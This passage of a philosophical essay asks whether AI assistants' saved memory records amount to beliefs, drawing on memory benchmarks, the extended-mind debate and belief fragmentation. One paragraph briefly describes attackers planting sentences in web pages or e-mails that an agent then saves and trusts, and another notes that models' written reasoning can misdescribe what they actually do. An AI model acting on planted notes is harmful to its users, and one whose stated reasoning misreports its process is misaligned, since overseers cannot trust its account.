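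### Keeping records true

A saved sentence can become false when the user's circumstances change. OpenAI gives the example of a user who returns to California from Singapore and asks for a late take-out dinner. With a stale memory, ChatGPT recommends places in Singapore. The newer system is supposed to change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

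This complicates the requirement that beliefs last. The first sentence would have lasted longer unedited, but a traveller who still believed in August that her July trip was ahead of her would be badly confused. The information that the trip takes place in July 2026 should persist, but its wording has to change for it to stay useful. The first sentence also can't be interpreted by itself, because "July" and "going" depend on when someone wrote it.

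LongMemEval, a 2024 benchmark by Wu, Wang and colleagues, has 500 questions about long chat histories. Some ask about details that the user later updated, and others ask about things the user never mentioned, so the assistant should say it doesn't know. Accuracy dropped by about 30% when commercial assistants and models with long context windows had to keep track of information over many sessions.

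In MemoryAgentBench (2025), Hu, Wang and McAuley gave systems a long series of facts in which later ones replaced earlier ones. Every system they tested on the longest series answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly when the questions required combining several updated facts. Systems did far better when a question required only one updated fact. This resembles the gap between recalling an edited fact and reasoning from it, although here the facts were in text rather than in the model's weights.

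A wrong answer may come from a bad record or from a model that misuses a good one. *HaluMem* (2025) therefore checks what a system extracts from conversations and how it updates its records before testing the final answers. The memory systems it tested invented information at both earlier stages, and these errors carried over into the answers. An invented memory could still count as a belief, since people have false beliefs too, but a user who wants to correct it won't find a statement in the conversation that it came from.

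These tests used older systems. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own results for 2025 and 2026.

| What OpenAI tested | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The improvement is large, but OpenAI chose the questions, and about a quarter of the answers that depended on the passage of time were still wrong.

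### Records that stay idle

Most of a person's standing beliefs are not in use at any moment, so the fact that most saved records are also unused doesn't rule out treating them as standing beliefs. If Isabella's stream contains a sentence about the café's opening hours and nobody has asked about them, the sentence goes unused, much like a reader's belief that kangaroos are marsupials.

The record about the refrigerator is a harder case because Henry needed it and the software didn't retrieve it. A person can also overlook something he believes, but asking him whether the keys are in the refrigerator would usually remind him. In the example above, if there is room for only one record, no question can remind the agent in this way, because the wedding record always scores at least 1.99 and the refrigerator record at most 1.14. Recency also depends on when a record was last retrieved, so the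 record that has gone longest without retrieval keeps the lowest recency score until it is retrieved.

A standing belief shouldn't require that much luck. If a direct question would bring a record into the context, the record seems close enough to something a person believes but has failed to think of. A record that no question would retrieve is more like the shopping list behind the refrigerator. Many records will fall in between, because a system may retrieve them for some questions but not others.

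Pausing an assistant's memory raises the same issue for all the records at once. While memory is paused, the assistant keeps talking and planning trips as though it had never learned that the village hotel is closed. The record still exists, but it doesn't guide what the assistant says or plans, as a belief would. A sleeping person doesn't use the belief that the hotel is closed either, but still has it, because the sleeper isn't answering questions or making plans without it. Turning memory back on makes the record a candidate for standing belief again.

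Idle records help support causal separability. Like the query log in Zhao's system, a log of retrieved records can show that the model never saw the note about the train when it judged the butler. The information might still have reached the model another way, such as through a reflection based on the note. The idle note could also have affected the scores of other records, but that effect would be an artifact of the scoring, unrelated to the note's subject.

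ChatGPT may list sources under an answer, such as a past chat or a saved memory, but OpenAI notes that the list may not include every factor that shaped the response.

### Contradictory records and fragmented belief

Suppose Clouseau uses an assistant for the butler's case in one project and for his holiday in another. The first project's memory contains "The village hotel is closed for the season", and the second's contains "The village hotel is open all year". On Monday, in the first project, the assistant calls the butler a liar. On Tuesday, in the second, it recommends the hotel. It may seem wrong to say that the assistant believes both statements.

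Bendaña and Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, argue that people store beliefs in much this way, in separate fragments that they can access independently. They reject the picture of a single "web of belief", in which all of a person's beliefs guide her reasoning together and a change to one adjusts the rest to stay consistent. On their view, a belief and its negation can remain indefinitely in different fragments, but if both are in the same fragment, a process starts to remove the conflict. The philosopher David Lewis, whom they call a paragon of rationality, noted that he held inconsistent beliefs about the directions of streets and railroads in Princeton.

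Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite experiments on conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In a second room, experimenters ring the bell without feeding the dog until it stops salivating at the sound. Back in the first room, the bell makes the dog salivate again. This can happen even after 160 trials without food, and people show the same effect. The two argue that the later training changed only the fragment active in the second room, and that a copy of the original belief survived in another fragment. They predict that the beliefs with the most copies will be the hardest to change.

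Some of this fits assistants well. Anthropic gives each project its own memory, which Claude doesn't use in other projects, so the two sentences about the hotel may never be used together. The division doesn't require separate files. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between having two databases and having one that is only half accessible at a time. By that standard, a single memory stream is fragmented too, because the agent retrieves only some of its records in each situation.

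Similarly, if a user corrects a saved memory but leaves a copy of the mistake in an old chat, the mistake may return when the assistant draws on that chat. Telling the assistant "Don't mention this again" is especially like the dog's training in the second room, since it reduces the response but leaves the source intact. So deleting one record may not remove the belief, if there is one. This doesn't by itself count against functional discreteness, which doesn't require a belief to have only one copy.

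Persistent memory is less like standing belief when contradictory records appear in the same context. On the human theory, the contradiction should prompt revision. But Anthropic warns that if two of its coding agent's instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily, and it advises users to remove such conflicts. Users can also ask Claude to look for conflicts and propose changes for them to approve. With Codex, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, the instruction file closer to the current folder overrides earlier ones because it comes later in the prompt. That rule is sensible for instructions but not for factual questions, such as whether the hotel is open, because a sentence's position in the prompt has nothing to do with its truth.

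The comparison therefore answers the objection that records can't be beliefs because a believer couldn't hold contradictory beliefs and act on each at different times. It doesn't show that the records are beliefs. Much of the human evidence concerns conditioned associations, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum invite readers who want a stricter notion of belief to substitute "information". An assistant that never noticed the conflict, even with both sentences in front of it, would still look less like Lewis and more like a system that only stores sentences.

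### Summaries that join several facts

A summary can make facts hard to separate. Suppose the assistant has merged its notes into one sentence that reads, "The butler is lying, because the hotel was closed and the morning train no longer runs." Clouseau then learns that the hotel was open. If the notes were separate, he could delete the one about the hotel. With the merged sentence, he also has to decide whether "because" is still true and whether the fact about the train is enough to conclude that the butler is lying.

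If he tells the assistant about the hotel and lets it rewrite the summary, a neural network makes those decisions. It may change only what it should, but it may also drop the train or soften the verdict. OpenAI says that information drawn from old chats can change as ChatGPT updates what is most useful to remember, whereas saved memories stay until the user deletes them. A fair test of discreteness would correct one fact, let the system rewrite its memory, and check whether every unrelated fact was still there. Checking only the system's final answers would miss a lost fact unless one of the questions depended on it.

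The reflections in Park's village keep more of the structure. "Klaus is dedicated to his research" also combines several observations, but it comes with the numbers of the records that support it. If one of those records were wrong, software could find the reflections that depended on it and have the model reconsider them. A person does something similar when she learns that one of her reasons was mistaken, although people often can't remember their reasons.

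The merged sentence can still count as a belief even though it contains several claims, since people believe complicated things too. But it may be the only place where the system stores those claims. One readable record would then serve as several beliefs, and we couldn't tell from the number of records or their wording which of those beliefs could change alone.

### The same record with a new model

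Companies replace the models behind their assistants every few months, but the saved records can stay unchanged. Suppose a saved note is "The butler claims that he came back on the morning train". An older model ignores the word "claims" and treats the train journey as a fact, while its successor doesn't. The note's wording and its meaning in English are the same for both models, but they would draw different conclusions about the butler.

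Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Science of Belief*, describe a theory on which cognitive science should discover what a belief is by studying its causes, its relations to other mental states and the behaviour it produces. On a theory like that, a system can keep the text and still lose the belief. The older system arguably believed that the butler took the train, while the newer one believes only that he claimed to. The belief seems to have changed even though the sentence has not, because only the older system would have let the butler go.

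Most model replacements are probably less dramatic. A person can keep a belief for forty years while getting better at seeing what follows from it, and a smarter model may likewise make better use of the same belief. Suppose both models infer from "The hotel is closed" that nobody slept there, and the newer one also infers that the hotel's restaurant won't have served dinner. It would be odd to say that the old belief had gone.

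Coding agents suggest that the effect of a stored text depends on which model reads it. Anthropic offers an audit that checks saved instruction files for, among other things, instructions written for older models. Some sentences in these files no longer suit the model that reads them, even though the text hasn't changed. Anthropic also lets users import memories from other companies' assistants, which makes the same issue easy to test. One could give two models the same hundred records, ask questions that depend on each record, and count how often the models reach the same conclusions. A high count would support treating the records as the same beliefs in both systems, while a low count would mean that the systems share little more than the text.

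## Whether the belief belongs to the network, the text or the whole system

In Park's simulated village, one language model ran every inhabitant. John Lin's memory stream contains the statement that he thinks Sam Moore is a kind and nice man. Suppose that Isabella's contains nothing about Sam. The weights are the same for both, so if John believes that Sam is kind and Isabella doesn't, the difference must come from the text. But the text can't be the whole explanation either, because another model may draw different conclusions from the same notes. Shanahan's distinction between a model and the system built around it suggests that the believer could be the model and its notes together.

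### The argument that an agent's language of thought is English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini favour attributing beliefs to the whole system. They ask whether artificial agents can have wellbeing, which on many theories depends on whether they have desires. Their main example is the "language agent", a program like Park's that lets a language model observe, remember and plan. They compare the model to the agent's cerebral cortex. In their view, the agent's beliefs and desires are sentences in its files, and the program gives those sentences their roles by specifying how the model processes them.

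Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test this proposal against three conditions from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Beliefs and desires must have contents that the world can match or fail to match, they must have causal powers, and the generalisations of common sense psychology must be largely true of them. A sentence in the agent's memory, such as "The refrigerator is empty", can be true or false. They argue that its presence there directly affects what the agent does, and that people can predict the agent's behaviour by reading its memory. They conclude that language agents satisfy the language of thought hypothesis, with English as the language. The hypothesis holds that thinking uses sentence-like symbols inside the mind.

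The premise about causal role is false if "direct" means that nothing comes between the sentence and the behaviour, because the program has to select the sentence and the network has to turn it into activations that produce the answer. But people also have to recall a belief before they can act on it, so the argument needs only a weaker premise, that the sentence affects behaviour in the way its meaning would suggest whenever it is relevant. Isabella's party makes the weaker premise plausible for her. It was false of the invented record that Henry's keys were in the refrigerator, because the program never retrieved it.

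The conclusion about English is also stronger than the argument supports, because Fodor's hypothesis is about how a mind processes its symbols as well as what it stores.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider an objection about fiction. A novelist could decide what each of her characters believes and wants, work out what each would do next, and write the story that way. If Park's villagers have beliefs, her characters seem to have them too. They reply that this is a problem for anyone who accepts the leading theories of belief. That is fair, but it leaves open who the believer is. If the novelist keeps a card that reads "Isabella wants to hold a party", the card records her belief about a character. Similarly, the model might be the author and Isabella a character.

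The comparison is imperfect because the novelist has a life and plans of her own and can throw the card away if the plot needs it. The village program uses the model only to work out what the villagers perceive, think and do. If anything in the system has beliefs about the party, Isabella's part of it seems a better candidate than a separate author.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that a written record can be part of a person's mind. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down information that most people would remember. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and goes to 53rd Street. Inga hears about it too, remembers the address and goes. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed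 it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

Gertler divides their case into two claims. The first is that an outside device, such as a calculator someone always carries and uses, can be part of that person's thinking. The second, which she considers more contentious, is that particular beliefs can be outside the brain. The second claim is the one that matters for a model's notes.

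Not every record a person can look up is a belief, or people would believe everything in the telephone directory. Clark and Chalmers therefore list four features of Otto's relationship to his notebook. The table shows how they apply to a model's notes.

| Otto and his notebook | Notes that have this feature | Notes that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | notes the program loads at the start of every session | notes that a search often misses |
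| He can get the information easily | notes already in the context window | notes the system can't reach because the user has paused memory |
| He accepts what he reads automatically | notes the model relies on without checking | notes the model rejects because of its training |
| He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there for that reason | perhaps notes the model wrote after accepting a claim | notes a user or developer wrote |

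The last feature is the hardest for a machine to have, since nobody knows whether a language model does anything consciously. But Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether belief requires it, because a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or tampering with her memory. Without that requirement, the notes that a coding agent loads in every session closely resemble Otto's notebook. Notes that a program has to search for resemble it to varying degrees.

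Otto already has a mind, so the argument can show that a record belongs to an existing believer, but it doesn't show that a language model and its files together form a believer. However, the usual objection that the notebook is outside Otto's head has less force for a computer, because a file of notes on one disk is no more external to the system than a file of weights on another.

The same record may also store a belief for two believers, so the question of whose belief it is may have more than one right answer. In Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*, a nephew replaces Otto's full notebook with a laptop that can search his entries. If Otto used an AI assistant instead, its saved note about the museum might have all four features for him and at least some of them for the assistant.

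### Objections to the notebook

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that cognition must involve content that isn't borrowed from elsewhere. The words in Otto's notebook mean something only because people have conventions for using them, whereas Inga's memory supposedly doesn't get its meaning from any convention. The words in a model's notes, like those in Otto's notebook, depend on convention for their meaning.

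But Adams and Aizawa don't require every part of a cognitive state to have unborrowed content. A state made up of a note and the activations computed from it might qualify if the activations had unborrowed content. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Mollo and Millière that activations could have it. When developers train a model on people's preferences, the training selects internal states partly because they lead to factually accurate answers, which could give those states the function of representing the world. This would answer the objection for the whole system. The objection would still apply to the view that the sentence alone is the belief, since only the activations would have unborrowed content.

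The philosopher Robert Rupert objected that notebooks don't behave like human memory. People who have learned to associate one word with another find it harder to learn to pair the first word with a different one, because the old pair interferes. They also tend to remember words better if they produced the words themselves. Otto's notebook shows neither effect, so Rupert doubted that a science of memory should group it with Inga's memory.

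This objection is serious for anyone who thinks psychology will discover what beliefs are by studying people. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that language agents may have no beliefs on such a theory. But the 1990 argument doesn't require memories to interfere with one another, and entries in a file are more discrete than human memories because they don't interfere. Interference can return when a network reads the file, as it did when models confused an old record with its replacement.

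The philosopher Kim Sterelny pointed out that other people can tamper with a notebook. Someone could change the museum's address to mislead Otto, which is much harder to do to Inga's memory. Otto therefore has reason to check what he reads, but if he checks every entry, he no longer accepts the information automatically and treats the notebook more like advice from a stranger.

The problem is worse for an AI agent that saves text from web pages and e-mails, because an attacker can plant a sentence in them. An agent that automatically accepts its notes is easy to deceive, while one that questions every note doesn't treat the notes as things it already believes. It makes sense to check a claim before saving it and to control who can edit the file afterwards. A note kept that way could be as secure as many human memories, which other people can also distort, for example with leading questions.

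### A sentence that does nothing until a network reads it

The most serious objection to the proposal that text supplies discrete beliefs is that a sentence has no effects of its own. The note "The village hotel is closed for the season" leads to the conclusion that the butler is lying only because a network reads it, and the network's response depends on weights as tangled as Network A's. Further training could change the conclusions the network draws from every note at once. The critic concludes that storing separate sentences in a file does not give the system separate beliefs.

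One reply is that Ramsey and colleagues never required a belief to work by itself. They accepted that Henry's belief about his keys depends on other beliefs. The semantic networks they thought compatible with common sense also need a program to search them, and changing that program could change the effect of every proposition they store. If depending on a shared reader, such as this program, ruled out discrete beliefs, those networks wouldn't contain any either.

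This reply answers the objection that the notes need a network, but it doesn't show that the network uses each note separately. The program that searches a semantic network can follow one link without using the others, but a language model may let two lines affect each other in ways unrelated to their meaning. Experiments are needed to test whether it does, and results so far are better for looking up a stated fact than for combining several.

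Another problem with the reply is that text restores propositional modularity only for what somebody or something has written down. To conclude anything from the note about the hotel, the model has to know that closed hotels don't take guests. That fact isn't in the file, so it must come from the weights. If the weights don't contain discrete beliefs, the system has discrete beliefs about this hotel but none about hotels in general. Henry's background beliefs, however, are supposed to be discrete too, since he could forget one fact about refrigerators and remember the rest.

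A different reply concerns what the stored sentences mean. A critic in an online discussion imagined an agent whose program saves the opposite of each task and reverses it again when it reads the list. If the file contains "Do not write a poem about existential risk", the agent writes one. The defenders of language agents responded that stored sentences can lack their ordinary English meanings, as long as a translation that gives each sentence's role can be recovered from the agent's architecture. Here the translation is to reverse every task.

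That works well when ordinary program code does the reversing, because a programmer can read the code, but less well when the network determines what a sentence leads to. The smallest Pythia model largely missed the word "not", while a much larger one with the same basic design took account of it. Researchers couldn't have worked out from the architecture which model did which, so they had to test them, and would have to test them again after further training.

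There may also be no translation that works sentence by sentence. T(s) is the proposition that a stored sentence s amounts to for the system, and the reversed task list needs only one rule for T. If the role of s also depends on the rest of the context, c, the translation has to be T(s, c). Some dependence on context is harmless, since "He has left" means different things after a sentence about the butler and after one about the cook. But if adding a line about the hotel's wallpaper changed what the system concluded from "The hotel is closed", one would need the whole file to translate any part of it, and no single sentence would have a role of its own.

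The replies leave a good case for treating the note as a separate part of the belief, provided that it has roughly the same effect whatever unrelated text surrounds it. But the note isn't the whole belief. The belief that the hotel is closed belongs to a system that stores the sentence and can use it, much as the ability to play a piece of music belongs to a pianist with a score rather than to the score. Another system may hold the same belief in its weights, just as another pianist may play the piece without a score.

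### A log of what the system believes

Chalmers would like researchers to be able to list an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change, which he calls "thought logging". In his example, a chess program's log records its goal of winning, the probability of 0.8 it gives to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square, and its resulting goal of making that move. A complete log would be impossible, because anyone who believes that the hotel is closed arguably also believes that the hotel is closed or the moon is made of cheese, along with infinitely many similar statements. The log would have to be limited to attitudes that are active or important.

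A log like this may look the same as an agent's file of notes, but deleting a note can change what the agent does, while deleting a line from the log changes only the researchers' record. A log of Network A could put "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur" on separate lines even though the same 73 numbers store both. So an accurate log would not show that a system's beliefs are functionally discrete.

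Chalmers also proposes "reason logging", which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial role in forming it. For Clouseau, this would mean recording whether he used his belief about the hotel, the train or both. Such a log requires causal separability, because if there is no fact about which note a network used, there is no link to record.

Chalmers calls written reasoning "pre-interpreted" because its steps are already sentences, but he sees three limits to using it as a ready-made log of a model's attitudes. The sentences may misdescribe what the model is doing, as tests with hints have confirmed, and they probably leave out important attitudes. Written reasoning is also of little use for studying a system that doesn't reason in writing. Such a system can be asked to explain its answer, but the explanation plays no part in producing that answer, so there is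 less reason to expect it to be accurate.

Chalmers doesn't think a system needs stored sentences, or an architecture built around beliefs and desires, to have propositional attitudes. He is also willing to use a broader notion, "generalized propositional attitudes", that doesn't require a mind. For example, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of 70. On this broader notion, a language model can have attitudes with or without a file of notes.

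There may also be no single correct log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, points out that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may explain an agent's behaviour and internal organisation equally well. If a villager's conduct fits both a wish to hold a party and a wish to please her neighbours by holding one, anyone compiling the log would have to choose between them. Notes provide some evidence, because a file that mentions only the party favours the simpler explanation, but they can't settle the matter, because the agent may have goals that nobody wrote down.

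### Belief without stored sentences

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if we need to attribute them to it to make good sense of its behaviour. They and others who deny that beliefs must be discrete inner states see no need for text to make up for a network's lack of such states.

Millière and Buckner describe how Lederman and Mahowald ask whether a language model is like a library, which passes on the meanings of its books without meaning anything itself. Language models can invent names for new things, such as the parts of a picture they have just drawn with keyboard characters. Nobody has used those names before, so the model can't simply be passing on their meanings. Lederman and Mahowald propose that the model intends the names to refer to those parts, if crediting it with beliefs and intentions is the most workable way to explain what it does.

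Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are less sure that behaviour supports this. They think the most serious difficulty is instability, because a small change in a question can change the answer. They suggest two replies: each conversation might create a new agent with its own beliefs, or a single agent might have the steady goal of pleasing the user and say different things to achieve it. On the second reply, an inconsistent answer could be a lie. Neither reply settles the question for them, and they note that agents that start each session afresh have no lasting beliefs to build on.

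Many agents now have persistent memory, so that last point no longer applies to all of them. A system that reads the same notes every morning will probably behave more consistently from one day to the next. Interpretationists look for consistent behaviour, so saved text can matter to them even if it isn't itself the belief.

Text may also help a system meet the requirement that beliefs be revisable. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Grace Helton's argument that people believe only what they could give up in the face of strong evidence. A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so on Helton's view what it learned in training may not count as belief. But the model can respond to new evidence in its context, and Goldstein and Levinstein accept that it might therefore have active beliefs without having stored ones. Notes that the system can rewrite when it gets new evidence would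 partly make up for the missing stored beliefs.

Schwitzgebel also attributes belief to the whole system, based on what it is disposed to do, though he adds that full belief involves conscious experience. For machines that may not be conscious, he introduces "belief*", which doesn't require consciousness. A model believes* something if it affirms it when asked, uses it when relevant, rarely denies it, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and continues to do so until it gets contrary evidence. In March 2025, he judged that language models met this standard for common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but not in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, its answer was sometimes cobalt, which is correct, and sometimes iron.

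Schwitzgebel also imagines a nursing robot that knows which drawer a patient's pills are in. If someone secretly moves the pills, the robot will go to the old drawer, and people will naturally say it thinks they are still there, whether the location is stored in its weights or in a text file. Schwitzgebel thinks the robot would, strictly speaking, only believe* this, because something without conscious experience is at best an in-between case of a believer as the word is now used. But he expects people to drop the asterisk because talk of belief helps them predict what the robot will do, and he thinks the word's meaning may eventually change to fit.

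Ramsey and colleagues would reply that people ordinarily treat beliefs as causes too. When people say that Clouseau suspects the butler because he believes the hotel is closed, they seem to mean that one inner state produced another. Schwitzgebel answers that "because" can also refer to a disposition, as when a glass breaks because it is fragile. He accepts that people sometimes think of beliefs as separate stored causes, but in his view they also think of them as dispositions, and philosophers may choose the more useful notion.

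His answer explains how a belief can account for an action without being a stored sentence, but not how to tell which of two beliefs accounts for it. When Clouseau reached his verdict, he was disposed to use both what he knew about the hotel and what he knew about the train. A dispositionalist could look for a difference in what Clouseau consciously thought at the time, or accept that sometimes there is no fact about which belief he used.
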